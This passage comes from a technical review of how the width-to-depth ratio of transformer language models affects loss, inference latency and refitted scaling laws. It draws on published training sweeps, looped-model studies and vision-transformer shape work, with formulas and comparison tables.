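| Best | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Twice | 23 | 11% | 0.03 |
| Four times | 8 | 42% | 0.12 |

Doubling or halving the depth therefore changes the total loss by less than 2 percent. The loss in Kaplan and colleagues' runs varied randomly by about 0.02 nats, so most of the shapes they compared would have looked nearly alike. Liu and Gore draw the same conclusion, saying that any ratio between 20 and 180 adds less than 5 percent to the reducible loss (the part above L₀). The formula above gives closer to 7 percent at both ends of that range, because the shape terms make up half of the reducible loss when the split between N and D is compute-optimal.

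The formula fails on Kaplan and colleagues' extreme case. It predicts a gap of 0.29 nats between their 6-layer and 48-layer models, but they measured about 0.07. A 1/layers term probably grows too fast when there are only a few layers.

A flat optimum helps a builder with a latency limit because, near the best shape, changing the depth has little effect on loss but may have a large effect on running time. However, making up for the lost quality with extra width takes many more parameters. Halving the number of layers doubles the depth term, which then equals two thirds of the original shape-dependent loss. To match the original loss, the width term must fall by half, which requires twice the original width and 2N parameters. With a third of the layers, the depth term alone equals the entire original shape-dependent loss, so no width is enough.

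The same formula gives the best shape when time is the fixed budget. Suppose that the time per token is the time to read the parameters plus a fixed overhead for each layer, and that D is given. One percent more width lengthens the reads by 2 percent. One percent more layers lengthens the reads and the overhead by 1 percent each. At the best shape, both changes must lower the loss equally per millisecond, which gives

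width/layers = a/(2b) × (1 + overhead per layer / read time per layer)

If reading the parameters takes nearly all the time, the best ratio of width to depth is the same as for a fixed N. If overhead matters, the best model is shallower. An H100 reads a layer of width 4,096 in about 0.12 milliseconds at 16 bits per parameter. At that width, the low estimate of overhead from Chen's timings, 0.11 milliseconds per layer, gives a best ratio of about 122, or 34 layers. The high estimate, 0.35 milliseconds, gives about 250, or 16 layers. On the slower L4, an overhead of 0.11 milliseconds would raise the best ratio only to 69.

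These ratios would be lower if the calculation accounted for the partial overlap between overhead and chip time. However, the loss formula seems to exaggerate the penalty for shallow models, and correcting that would raise them.

### What the Chinchilla runs can test

Aspect ratios in Hoffmann and colleagues' runs ranged only from 40 to 109. Over that range, the formula predicts that shape changes the shape-dependent loss by at most about 3 percent, or 0.01 nats at 1.5 billion parameters. That is half the random variation Kaplan and colleagues saw between runs and about equal to the average error of the fit. The data therefore contain almost no direct comparisons of shape at equal size, and the evidence for two separate terms comes from how the loss falls as the models grow.

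Width and depth also grow together in these runs. Liu and colleagues found that the number of layers rises roughly as width^0.67. If that relation were exact, 1/layers would be another power of width, and a fit could separate the width and depth terms only by the slight curvature of their sum. The scatter around the relation helps only a little. In Farseer, another published set of runs that Liu and Gore examined, width is exactly proportional to depth, so a fit cannot separate the two coefficients at all. When Liu and colleagues held out a random fifth of their runs, the formula predicted them to within 0.4 percent, but those runs had the same narrow range of shapes as the others.

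The constant ratio also depends on the two exponents being equal. For a/width^p + b/layers^q, the general solution is

layers ∝ N^(p/(2q+p)), width ∝ N^(q/(2q+p))

With p = 0.98 and q anywhere in the fitted range of 0.9 to 1.5, the best ratio scales as N to a power between −0.03 and 0.13. For a model 100 times larger, the best ratio is therefore between 13 percent lower and 83 percent higher. The Chinchilla data fit both a constant ratio and a slowly rising one.

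### Accounts in which depth grows faster

An appendix to *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general solution, but the paper's own experiments point the other way. They trained byte-level models of 152 shapes at twelve sizes, from 0.3 to 50 million parameters. The best depth grew as N^0.46 and the best width as N^0.27, so the best ratio of width to depth fell with size. The fitted best depth rises from about 5 layers at 1 million parameters to about 32 at 50 million, where the ratio is roughly 11.

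The theoretical account concerns how strongly a model's output reacts to small changes in its input. In a linear regression, fitting noise provably raises both this sensitivity and the prediction error. In the language models with at least 10 million parameters, shapes with lower loss also had lower sensitivity, with a correlation of at least 0.95 at each size. At 1 and 1.6 million parameters, the correlation was slightly negative. The theory does not predict the exponent of 0.46, which is purely a fit.

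That fit is uncertain because loss changes little near the best depth. At 20 million parameters, the losses of models with 20 to 48 layers differ by about 0.002 nats per byte, and halving the best depth of 24 layers raises the loss by only 0.008. Sun and colleagues also tried a formula with separate width and depth terms. It predicted losses almost as well at sizes left out of the fit (an error of 0.072 against 0.070), and its predictions led to better choices of shape at those sizes. They started from one set of optimiser settings and used attention heads of dimension 4, far smaller than the 128 in Llama 3.1 8B. Extending their curve to 8 billion parameters gives a best depth of about 330 layers, but they make no claim for models of that size.

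### The claim that width should grow faster

Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, argue that transformers are too deep. They trained 30 models of 27 million to 7 billion parameters and fitted a law that adds a penalty beyond a critical depth. They attribute the penalty to training signals that fade on their way back to the early layers. They conclude that the best width grows as C^0.34 and the best depth as C^0.12.

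The derivation does not support those exponents. It assumes the model is below the critical depth, where the penalty is zero, so the loss depends on shape only through layers × width². The equations for depth and width are then identical, so they cannot determine the ratio of width to depth. The paper's final formula, with the constants it lists, gives about 0.28 for both exponents, which would imply a constant aspect ratio.

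The evidence for a critical depth is also weak. At width 512, the loss was 3.435 with 16 layers, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32. Fahim and Karim ran each model once, with the same learning rate, so a rise and fall of 0.03 nats could be noise. The fitted exponent for model size has a confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.65, which includes zero, meaning no effect of size. Fahim and Karim advise never using more than 2.5 × ln(width) layers, but their own best 3-billion-parameter model has 40, about twice that limit.

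Their billion-parameter runs are more useful than their theory, because they cover a wide range of shapes at nearly equal size. The table compares five models of about 1.1 billion parameters with the Chinchilla formula of Liu and Gore. Both columns of losses are relative to the 24-layer model, which did best:

| Layers | Width | Aspect ratio | Measured extra loss | Extra loss by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
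| 12 | 2,560 | 213 | 0.026 | 0.060 |
| 24 | 1,792 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| 48 | 1,280 | 27 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| 64 | 1,152 | 18 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| 80 | 1,024 | 13 | 0.157 | 0.073 |

The formula places the optimum about right, although nobody fitted it to these models. It overstates the penalty for the shallow model by a factor of two, and overstated it even more for Kaplan and colleagues' 6-layer model. It understates the penalty for the deepest models, though tuning the learning rate for each depth might have narrowed that gap. At 3 billion parameters the best of five shapes had a ratio of 61, so the best ratio hardly changed between 1 and 3 billion, and if anything depth grew faster than width. At 7 billion, Fahim and Karim compared only two shapes, which is too few to locate an optimum. The 32-layer model beat the 64-layer one by 0.12 nats, but it also had 8 percent more parameters.

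### A theory in which the data decide

Differences in data may partly explain the disagreement over how the best ratio changes. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025) solved a simplified transformer exactly in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*. The model receives example pairs from a linear relationship, which differs in every prompt, and predicts the answer for a new input. Each layer ends up performing one step of gradient descent on the examples, so depth is the number of steps. Width sets how many dimensions of the input the model keeps.

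If the inputs have the same statistical structure in every prompt, the model can store that structure in its parameters, and with enough examples one layer does as well as many. If the structure is randomly rotated from prompt to prompt, the model has to work it out afresh, and more layers help. In that second case Bordelon and colleagues obtained separate power laws for width and depth, with

layers ∝ width^ν

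at a fixed amount of compute. The exponent ν describes how quickly the variance of the inputs falls from their most important direction to the least important. With ν = 1 the best aspect ratio is constant, and with a larger ν depth grows faster than width. The exponents that Sun and colleagues fitted correspond to a ν of about 1.7. The theory uses attention without its usual softmax step, and solves only regression, so nobody can yet read off a value of ν for text.

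Models for other kinds of data show different trends. In particle physics, *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) compares several shapes at each of four sizes from 10 to 100 million parameters, with the learning rate and batch size tuned for every model. The loss again had a shallow minimum at each size, but the best aspect ratio grew roughly as √N. Since N is proportional to layers × width², the best models got wider as they grew while the number of layers stayed about the same, which corresponds to a ν of zero. A builder whose model will mostly handle code or mathematics therefore has reason to measure the best ratio on that data before adopting Chinchilla's ratio of 64, which comes from web text.

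## Training experiments that vary shape at a fixed size

The most direct way to find the best shape is to train models with the same number of parameters but different proportions on the same data, then compare them. Each shape needs its own training run, so these sweeps take a lot of compute, and their largest models have only about 2 billion parameters. Some researchers recorded only loss or test scores, while others also timed their models and found that the timings changed which shape looked best.

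### Sweeps that measure only quality

Early results were mixed, as McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) recount in *Gemstones*. In 2021 Tay and colleagues found that shape strongly affects how well a model does after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) but hardly affects its loss before fine-tuning. In 2022 Brown and colleagues found that among transformers with a separate encoder, shallow models sometimes beat deep ones of equal size. In 2023 Petty and colleagues reported that adding depth helped less and less in transformers with fewer than 400 million parameters.

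McLeish and colleagues then trained 22 models of 50 million to 2 billion parameters, with 3 to 80 layers and widths from 256 to 3,072. The aspect ratios run from 3.2 to 320, compared with 40 to 109 in Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. Every model trained on 350 billion tokens, so even the largest saw about 175 tokens per parameter, far beyond the compute-optimal 20. These are the shapes at the two largest sizes:

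| Layers | Width | Aspect ratio | Total parameters (millions) | Parameters in the layers (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1,280 | 36 | 1,013 | 885 |
| 18 | 1,792 | 100 | 1,047 | 867 |
| 8 | 2,560 | 320 | 1,044 | 786 |
| 50 | 1,536 | 31 | 1,924 | 1,769 |
| 27 | 2,048 | 76 | 1,905 | 1,699 |
| 12 | 3,072 | 256 | 2,008 | 1,699 |

Among the models with at least 500 million parameters, the deeper ones consistently had lower loss. The order was the same on four collections of web text, three of which the models had not trained on. At roughly equal training compute, the average score on eight multiple-choice tests also rose with depth.

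This leaves open which ratio is best at each size. At 1 and 2 billion parameters the deepest of three shapes did best, so an even deeper one might have done better. But models can also be too deep. The models of width 256 with 71 and 80 layers, whose aspect ratios are below 4, needed about 50 percent more operations than the most efficient shapes to reach the same loss.

In the runs described earlier, Fahim and Karim found that a somewhat wider shape was best at about 1.1 billion parameters, with a width-to-layers ratio of 75, but they used one learning rate for every shape. McLeish and colleagues divided their learning rate by width × √layers, after tests on four extreme shapes showed that the same base rate was then best for all of them. A rate that suits a 24-layer model may be too high for a 48-layer one, which would explain part of the disagreement.

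### What a small penalty can hide

As the last column of the table shows, models of equal total size can have different numbers of parameters in their layers. McLeish and colleagues match the total parameter count, which includes the embedding table and an equally large output table. These two tables hold a quarter of the parameters in the 8-layer model and an eighth in the 36-layer model, so the 8-layer model has 11 percent fewer parameters in its layers. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, that difference alone raises its loss by about 0.014 nats. Matching totals is the right comparison under a memory limit, but it puts the wide models at a disadvantage in a test of depth against width in the layers themselves.

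The widest models were also the hardest to train. After about 50 billion tokens, the loss of some of them jumped suddenly and did not recover. McLeish and colleagues restarted them with more cautious settings, chosen as if the aspect ratio were only 100, but most of the extreme models still diverged after 350 billion tokens. Some of the measured penalty for width may therefore come from unsuitable training settings.

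Shape has only a small effect on loss. McLeish and colleagues fitted Hoffmann's formula, which has no term for shape, to their models below 1.8 billion parameters, and it predicted the losses of the three largest models with an average error of 0.63 percent. The formula gives nearly the same prediction for all three, so the average error must be at least a third of the gap between the lowest and highest losses. That gap is therefore at most about 2 percent, or 0.05 nats, for aspect ratios from 31 to 256.

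Varying the shape also made it harder to fit a law for N and D. Hoffmann and colleagues' training-curve method picks the best model at each level of compute, which works well when every model is a scaled copy of the others. When shapes differ, many models are never the best at any level. McLeish and colleagues therefore fitted their law only to the models that touch the lower convex hull, which is the highest curve that bends only upwards and never rises above any of the losses. The best ratio of tokens to parameters was nearly constant and slightly above Hoffmann's. The exponent relating the best model size to compute was less stable. It was 0.46 with all the data, 0.50 with only the first 100 billion tokens of each run, and 0.80 with only the part after 120 billion.

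### Hours instead of operations

McLeish and colleagues found that deep models reached a given loss with the fewest operations, but wide models reached it in the fewest GPU hours. The least suitable shapes took more than three times as many GPU hours as the best ones to reach the same loss, but only about 50% more operations.

This is because they split each layer across many AMD chips, and a wide layer gives each chip more to do between data exchanges. They did not use pipeline parallelism, in which different chips hold different layers, and they warn that the advantage of width may not carry over to it. For a new machine, they suggest running each shape for a few training steps, recording the time per step, and refitting the law with the new times. The losses don't have to be measured again.

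These are training times, and a model in training processes thousands of tokens in parallel, so the ranking does not show which shape will answer a user fastest.

### Timing five shapes of one size

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Optimization and Architecture for Tiny Language Models*, measured both accuracy and speed for models that Huawei wanted to run on phones. They trained five shapes of a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, half Chinese and half English. They then timed untrained copies on one NVIDIA V100, an older data-centre chip, which wrote 510 tokens for each of 20 requests at once. Accuracy is the average over three multiple-choice tests, two in English and one in Chinese:

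| Layers | Width | Aspect ratio | Tokens per second | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,280 | 32 | 12.8 | 42.0 |
| 30 | 1,536 | 51 | 17.7 | 41.4 |
| 20 | 1,792 | 90 | 29.5 | 41.2 |
| 15 | 2,048 | 137 | 36.8 | 37.6 |
| 9 | 2,560 | 284 | 57.5 | 35.5 |

Deeper models were more accurate and slower, but the accuracy gains were uneven. Cutting depth from 40 layers to 20 more than doubled the speed and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, while cutting it from 20 to 15 increased speed by a quarter and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Tang and colleagues recommend about 20 layers for a model of this size.

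The time per token is almost exactly proportional to the number of layers. The 40-layer model has 4.4 times as many layers as the 9-layer model and took 4.5 times as long, although each of its layers is only a quarter as large. This pattern is consistent with framework overhead, and a second test supports that reading. Tang and colleagues fixed the number of layers at 20 and varied the size of the feed-forward block, adjusting the width to compensate. Speed stayed between 28.4 and 28.7 tokens per second as the MLP-to-attention ratio went from about 0.75 to 3. Accuracy was highest at a ratio of about 2 and 3.5 points lower at 0.75. A builder in this position can choose the feed-forward size for accuracy alone.

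Accuracy is a rougher measure than loss. From 20 to 15 layers, the score on the Chinese test dropped by nearly 8 points, while the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest ending for a passage, barely moved. From 15 to 9 layers, the HellaSwag score dropped by 9 points and the Chinese score rose. Part of this is probably chance, since there was only one model per shape. Liu and Gore's formula predicts a loss only about 0.02 nats higher for the 15-layer shape than for the 20-layer one, which is no more than the variation Kaplan and colleagues saw between repeated runs. Either accuracy can swing by several points on a difference that small, or it reflects something that the average loss misses, as Tay and colleagues found for fine-tuned models.

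Tang and colleagues also trained about 30 configurations on only 5 billion tokens each. Depth and width both correlated with accuracy, with a rank correlation of up to 0.53, while feed-forward size showed no clear trend. A smaller vocabulary also helps by freeing parameters for more layers. A 100,000-token vocabulary took up 38 percent of the 1-billion-parameter model, while one limited to the 48,000 most frequent tokens, which cover 98 percent of the training text, took up 18 percent. Average accuracy rose from 40.4 to 41.2 when the freed parameters were used for more layers.

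### Choosing a shape for a latency limit

Tang and colleagues held N fixed and measured how speed changed. In *Nemotron-Flash*, Fu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) instead looked for the most accurate shape for a given generation time. They trained Llama-style models with 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 layers, each in several widths, on 100 billion tokens. They scored every model on eight tests of everyday reasoning and timed it on an A100 as it generated about 1,000 tokens for a single user.

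At a given parameter count, deeper models were generally more accurate, though the benefit levelled off as layers were added, which agrees with the two sweeps above. When models were compared by time instead, the advantage of depth disappeared at tight limits. With a limit of 3 seconds, or about 3 milliseconds per token, the best of the five depths was 12 layers. A 6-layer model that takes 3 seconds can be very wide but has too few layers to use the width well, while a 30-layer model has to be so narrow that it falls behind too. As the limit loosened, the best ratio of width to depth generally fell, so slower models should be relatively deeper.

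The exact curves depend on the device and the length of the reply, so Fu and colleagues propose a method instead of a fixed ratio. The method needs a loss law with separate terms for width, depth and training tokens. Liu and colleagues later fitted a law of the same form to the Chinchilla losses.

The builder trains a modest set of models with different widths and depths on the same data and fits the scaling law's constants to the results. The builder then times a wide range of shapes on the target machine, which requires no training, and discards every shape that exceeds the latency limit. From the remaining shapes, the builder chooses the one with the lowest predicted loss.

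The token count D has its own term in the formula, so for a given D it adds the same amount to the loss of every shape and doesn't affect which is best. This implies that the best shape for 100 billion tokens would also be the best for 15 trillion, which would help a builder who plans to overtrain. The sweep doesn't test this, because every model in it trained on 100 billion tokens.

Fu and colleagues tested the law beyond its data by fitting it to some of the shapes and predicting the perplexity of deeper, wider models. The predictions stayed within 5.3 percent of the measured values, an error of about 0.05 nats of loss. That is accurate enough to rule out bad shapes but too coarse to separate close ones, since Fahim and Karim's models with 12, 24 and 48 layers all fell within 0.03 nats of one another. The method may rank shapes better than the error suggests, because similar shapes are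 likely to share the same error, which wouldn't change their order. A stricter test would compare the predicted and actual order of several shapes with equal latency.

### Why a looser limit favours more layers

Together, the formula for time per token and Liu and Gore's law predict the trend that Fu and colleagues measured. The calculation below extends that work and does not appear in it.

The earlier calculation with time as the budget gave only the best ratio of width to layers. Carried through for a fixed time per token T, with a and b as the coefficients of the width and depth terms, it gives

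width = (a × T × memory bandwidth / (24b × bytes per parameter))^(1/3)

layers = T / (overhead per layer + read time per layer)

The overhead does not appear in the first equation. The best width is the same as if the chip spent all of T reading parameters, and the overhead only reduces the number of layers that fit into the time. On an H100 with 16-bit parameters, Liu and Gore's constants and the low estimate of 0.11 milliseconds of overhead per layer, the results are:

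| Limit per token (ms) | Best width | Best number of layers | Aspect ratio | Share of time spent on overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,070 | 7 | 290 | 78% |
| 3 | 2,990 | 17 | 170 | 63% |
| 10 | 4,470 | 40 | 110 | 43% |
| 30 | 6,440 | 74 | 88 | 27% |

Under a tight limit, each layer is small and quick to read, so the overhead takes up most of its time, and removing a layer frees a lot of time for width. Under a loose limit, the layers are large, the overhead matters less, and the best ratio falls towards 64, its value when only the parameter count is fixed. The measured optimum of 12 layers at 3 milliseconds comes from a slower chip and a coarse choice of depths, so its rough agreement with 17 is weak evidence for the constants. The direction of the trend is better supported, because any fixed overhead per layer would produce it.

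A latency limit affects other choices besides shape. Fu and colleagues also replaced ordinary attention with cheaper operations, keeping the number of layers the same and adjusting the width until every model took about 18 seconds to write 8,000 tokens. A model whose attention looks back only 512 tokens had 616 million parameters and a perplexity of 23.3 on Wikipedia text. One built with DeltaNet, which keeps a compact summary of earlier text instead of a growing cache, had 852 million parameters and a perplexity of 20.9. The difference in loss is 0.11 nats, twice the largest gap that shape could have caused among the 2-billion-parameter models above.

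Fu and colleagues searched for combinations of these operations by ranking candidates after short training runs. Across several architectures, the ranking by perplexity after short training had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the ranking after full training. A model builder could try the same shortcut on shapes, but it is least reliable for shapes with nearly equal losses, where it would help most.

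### Fewer parameters at the same depth

In an ordinary transformer, adding a layer increases both memory use and running time. A looped model runs the same layers several times, so it can increase running time without storing more layers. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) used this to shrink the model while holding the work per token constant.

Every model in their experiment executes 20 layers per token. In the looped versions, the first two and last two layers run once. The 16 steps in between come from a shared block of 8 layers run twice, 4 layers run four times, or 2 layers run eight times. At a width of 2,176, the costs are:

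| Times the shared block runs | Distinct layers | Memory for parameters (GB) | Operations per token (billions) | KV cache for 4,000 tokens (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary model) | 20 | 2.55 | 3.13 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 12 | 1.66 | 3.16 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.21 | 3.20 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.98 | 3.28 | 0.71 |

The memory for parameters falls by 62 percent, and the number of operations rises by less than 5 percent. Schwethelm and colleagues compared operation counts, not running times, but the formula for time per token suggests that running times would hardly change either. Sharing layers reduces the memory that the parameters occupy but not the amount the chip reads, because the chip has to read the shared layers again on each pass. The software also has to launch them again each time.

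How useful looping is depends on the machine. For one conversation on a small device, it cuts the combined memory for parameters and cache from 3.3 to 1.7 gigabytes. On an 80-gigabyte server chip, it raises the number of 4,000-token conversations that fit only from 105 to 108, because the caches take up nearly all the memory and looping doesn't shrink them.

Sharing parameters by running the same block several times also raises the loss. Schwethelm and colleagues ran 116 training runs at six compute budgets and compared the best models with and without sharing at each budget. Running the block twice raised the loss by 0.03 to 0.06 nats, four times by 0.05 to 0.08, and eight times by 0.09 to 0.12. The gap did not close with scale. At about 20 times the largest of those budgets, a model of width 2,176 that ran the block four times had a loss 0.061 nats higher than a model of the same width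 without sharing.

They summarised the penalty in one number by changing the size term in Hoffmann's formula. N is replaced by an effective size

N_eff = N_once + r^φ × N_shared

where N_once counts the parameters that run once, N_shared those in the shared block, and r the number of passes. If φ were 1, running a block r times would be as good as having r separate blocks. If φ were 0, the extra passes would bring nothing. The fit gave φ = 0.46, with a 95 percent interval from 0.41 to 0.53. By that estimate, a looped model of 410 million parameters with four passes matches an ordinary one of 580 million, but takes as much training compute as an ordinary one of 1 billion.

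The looped model is a poor choice under a time limit, because it saves 29 percent of the parameters but needs about 70 percent more operations per token than an ordinary model of equal quality. It makes sense only when memory is a tighter limit than time. The exchange rate φ also depends on the design. When Schwethelm and colleagues used hyperconnections to carry two parallel streams of information between passes, φ rose to 0.65, and models with two passes sometimes matched or beat the ordinary model. When they saved compute by training only on the last passes, φ fell to 0.38.

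### Time per token and time per answer

Looping can also add time while keeping memory fixed. In *One Model to Loop Them All*, Ladhak, Acharya and colleagues (2026) trained models that can run their middle section one to four times, with the number chosen when the model is used. This is close to an ideal test of depth because the parameters, training data and width are the same in every comparison.

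Their main model, Koi-4B, has 4 billion parameters in 52 blocks, each of which does the work of either attention or a feed-forward layer. The first pass executes all 52 blocks and each further pass repeats the middle 24, so two passes execute 76 blocks, 1.46 times as many as one pass. On an H100 with CUDA Graphs and a single user, two passes took 1.36 times as long per token as one. Four passes execute 2.4 times as many blocks as one and took 2.06 times as long per token. Some of the work for each token, such as the final output layer, does not repeat.

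Judged by latency per token, the extra passes look expensive. But Koi-4B reasons in writing before it answers, and with more passes it wrote less. Over eight demanding tests, its answers with two passes were on average 0.78 times as long as with one pass, and with four passes 0.67 times as long. A user who waits for a complete answer experiences

time per answer = time to first token + (tokens − 1) × time per token

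For long answers the first term is small, so the total time is roughly the number of tokens times the time per token. With two passes, that product changes by a factor of 1.36 × 0.78, or about 1.06, so the answer takes about 6 percent longer. The model's estimated score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of such tests, rises from 18 to 26. With four passes, the answer takes about 1.4 times as long and the score reaches 29.

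Ladhak and colleagues list the answer lengths for each test, and multiplying each by 1.36 gives a separate estimate of the writing time:

| Test | Length with two passes, relative to one | Estimated writing time, relative to one | Score with one pass | Score with two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR (questions about long documents) | 0.62 | 0.84 | 51.3 | 65.7 |
| GDPval-AA (professional tasks, Elo rating) | 0.63 | 0.86 | 611 | 899 |
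| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.68 | 0.92 | 12.1 | 22.9 |
| τ³-Bench (banking service) | 0.76 | 1.04 | 11.3 | 16.8 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.86 | 1.17 | 17.7 | 28.0 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 0.88 | 1.19 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.90 | 1.22 | 59.9 | 69.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 1.03 | 1.40 | 5.9 | 9.1 |

On three of the eight tests, the model that is slower per token finishes sooner. On Humanity's Last Exam it writes slightly more, so the full per-token slowdown carries over to its time per answer. Which of the two depths takes less time per answer therefore depends on the task. A shape that is s times slower per token finishes first if its answers are less than 1/s times as long as the other's. This threshold is 0.74 for two passes and 0.49 for four.

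These estimates combine a time per token measured on 128-token replies to a 1,024-token prompt with token counts from separate tests, which produced about 6,000 to 216,000 tokens per task. They also leave out the time to read prompts, which grows faster than the time per token as passes are added. With four passes, the time to first token was 2.33 times as long. For a one-line reply, or for an agent that reads long files and writes little, the time to first token makes up most of the total, and the extra depth is a clear loss.

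The shorter answers may also be partly due to how Ladhak and colleagues trained Koi-4B. In the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, they sent harder prompts to the settings with more passes. Koi-4B has no matching model without loops, so the quality of its one-pass setting can only be compared with that of other models. An earlier 4-billion-parameter looped model does have one, which allows a cleaner comparison. After training on 1 trillion tokens, the looped model averaged 65.1 percent on ten tests with one pass, and the ordinary model averaged 65.7 percent. The looped model averaged 70.9 percent with two passes and 72.4 percent with four, so most of the benefit came from the second pass.

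Nobody has yet measured answer length in a sweep of ordinary shapes. Tang and colleagues timed 510 tokens for every shape, and Fu and colleagues timed about 1,000. Those timings rank shapes correctly for replies of a fixed length. Using them to rank models that reason at length assumes that a 40-layer model and a 20-layer model need the same number of tokens to reach an answer. In Tang and colleagues' sweep, the 40-layer model took 2.3 times as long per token, so it would have to answer in fewer than 43 percent as many tokens to finish first. With two passes, the looped model did not come close to that reduction on any of the eight tests, but its second pass made each token take only 1.36 times as long. A deeper shape is most likely to answer sooner when the increase in depth is modest and the machine's overhead is low.

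## Scaling laws refitted to include shape

A training sweep compares only the shapes it includes. Predicting how other shapes would compare requires a scaling law with terms for shape and constants fitted to small runs. Several groups have fitted such laws since 2023. The laws differ in how shape enters the formula, and some forms cannot be used to choose a shape.

### A precedent from image models

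Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Getting ViT in Shape*, looked for the best proportions of a vision transformer under a fixed training budget. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, treats each patch as a token and processes all the patches in one pass. In place of a single term for the parameter count, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues gave the width, the number of layers and the feed-forward size a formula each:

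error = p/x^a + (q × x^b + s)/C^k + e

Here x is one of the three dimensions, C is the training compute, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term is the penalty for a small x. The second is the penalty for limited training. It grows with x because a larger model takes more compute per image and so sees fewer images. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of x:

x = (p × a × C^k / (q × b))^(1/(a+b))

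The best value of each dimension therefore grows as a power of the training compute, with exponent k/(a+b).

To estimate the exponents, they started from a large model with 40 layers of width 1,968 and a feed-forward size of 6,144. They then shrank one dimension at a time, keeping the other two large enough not to limit performance. They used a separate grid of small models to choose a starting shape to scale up, which had 10 layers of width 608. The procedure took 115 runs, compared with more than 400 for Hoffmann and colleagues.

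The exponents were about 0.45 for the number of layers, 0.22 for width and 0.6 for feed-forward size, so depth should grow faster than width. The aspect ratio (width divided by depth) falls from 61 in the small starting model to 43 in SoViT-400m, the largest model scaled up from it, which has 27 layers of width 1,152. Sun and colleagues also found that the best ratio falls with size in small language models, but *How to scale your HEP ML models* found that it rises.

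Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared SoViT-400m with ViT-g/14, an existing model with 1 billion parameters. They gave both the same training compute, which was enough for SoViT-400m to process 40 billion images and ViT-g/14 to process 16 billion. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, SoViT-400m classified 90.3 percent of images correctly and ViT-g/14 90.2 percent. SoViT-400m used 43 percent as many operations per image as ViT-g/14.

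Part of such a gain comes from size and part from shape, and a second experiment separates them. At a smaller budget, the shape-optimised model scored 78.5 percent on a test with ten labelled examples per class, and the standard ViT-B/14 scored 76.6 percent. A third model, with the standard proportions but the same size as the optimised one, scored between the two.

The reduction in inference compute was a by-product, because the budget covered training only. The method also counts operations instead of measuring time. That works for training image models, where operations and chip hours were correlated at about 0.99. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives the chip 256 patches to process at once, which keeps it busy with arithmetic. Operation counts predict speed much less well for a language model that writes one token at a time for one user.

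The best shape also varied by task. SoViT-400m scored 43.7 on an image segmentation test, below ViT-g/14's 44.8, and among small models the best shape for classification was not the best for captioning.

### A factor for the aspect ratio

Bian and colleagues brought shape into a law for language models, with upper limits on the parameter count, the training tokens and the latency. They kept Hoffmann's formula and multiplied it by a factor that depends on the aspect ratio R:

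L(N, D, R) = (E + A/N^α + B/D^β) × (1 + εR^γ)

To simplify the fit, they made the three exponents equal. They trained 63 models in all. Those used for the fit had 80 million to 339 million parameters, 3 to 24 layers and aspect ratios from 17 to 384. Most were trained on 20 or 40 tokens per parameter, and some of the smallest on 160. The fit gave an exponent of 0.61 and ε = 0.0011.

With these constants, the factor raises the loss by 1.7 percent at a ratio of 85, that of their 24-layer billion-parameter model, and by 3.2 percent at a ratio of 256, that of the 12-layer one. At equal N, the shallower shape's loss is therefore 1.6 percent higher, or nearly 0.05 nats. Because the factor multiplies the whole formula, the percentage increase is the same at every model size and number of training tokens.

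They then used the law to predict the losses of larger models that they had left out of the fit, and compared it with Hoffmann's formula fitted to the same runs:

| Test | Hoffmann's formula | With the shape factor |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error, larger models | 2.7% to 4.1% | under 1.2% |
| Mean squared error, larger models | 0.0033 | 0.0006 |
| Rank correlation, billion-parameter models | −0.40 | 1.00 |
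| Relative error, billion-parameter models, after fitting to only six runs | 11.8% to 13.4% | under 0.72% |

The rank correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Hoffmann's formula has no term for shape, so it can order models of one nominal size only by small differences in N and D. The shallower models in this set are slightly larger, so the formula gives them a slightly lower loss, which is the wrong order if depth helps. The list of billion-parameter models also contains only three shapes, so the new law's perfect score comes from only a few runs.

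The comparison with six runs is a fairer test of the shape factor because it covers a common mistake. Each size in that fit had one shape, picked at random, so fitting Hoffmann's formula mixes the effect of an odd shape into the effect of size, and the error grows in predictions for larger models. The fit with the shape factor needed 85 GPU hours of training runs, against 450 for the full set.

The other constants are fragile. When Bian and colleagues left out the runs with 160 tokens per parameter, the fitted value of A was about −16,000, which would mean that adding parameters makes a model worse. The remaining runs all had 20 tokens per parameter, and a fit to a single ratio cannot separate the size penalty from the data penalty. The fitted ε stayed at 0.0011 because shape varied independently of size and data. A builder who repeats the method therefore needs some heavily overtrained runs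 to separate size from data, and several shapes per size to measure ε well.

### A formula without a best ratio

The factor 1 + εR^γ always rises with R, so the formula, taken literally, makes the narrowest and deepest model the best one at any size. But the sweeps in the previous section and the theories before them all found that models can be too deep.

The form follows from the aspect ratios in the data. The runs at 80 million and 116 million parameters included ratios below 64, but at every larger size even the deepest model had a ratio of 64 or more. Over most of that range a higher ratio hurts, and the runs at those sizes could not have revealed a minimum below 64.

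If, under this law, loss always falls with more layers at a given N, the best shape is the deepest one that meets the latency limit, and a builder can find it from timings alone. The law adds only an estimate of how much loss rises for each layer removed. By contrast, the law that Fu and colleagues fitted for *Nemotron-Flash* has separate terms for width and depth, so it can place the best shape at a depth below what the limit allows.

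Fahim and Karim made the opposite choice and penalised only models beyond their critical depth:

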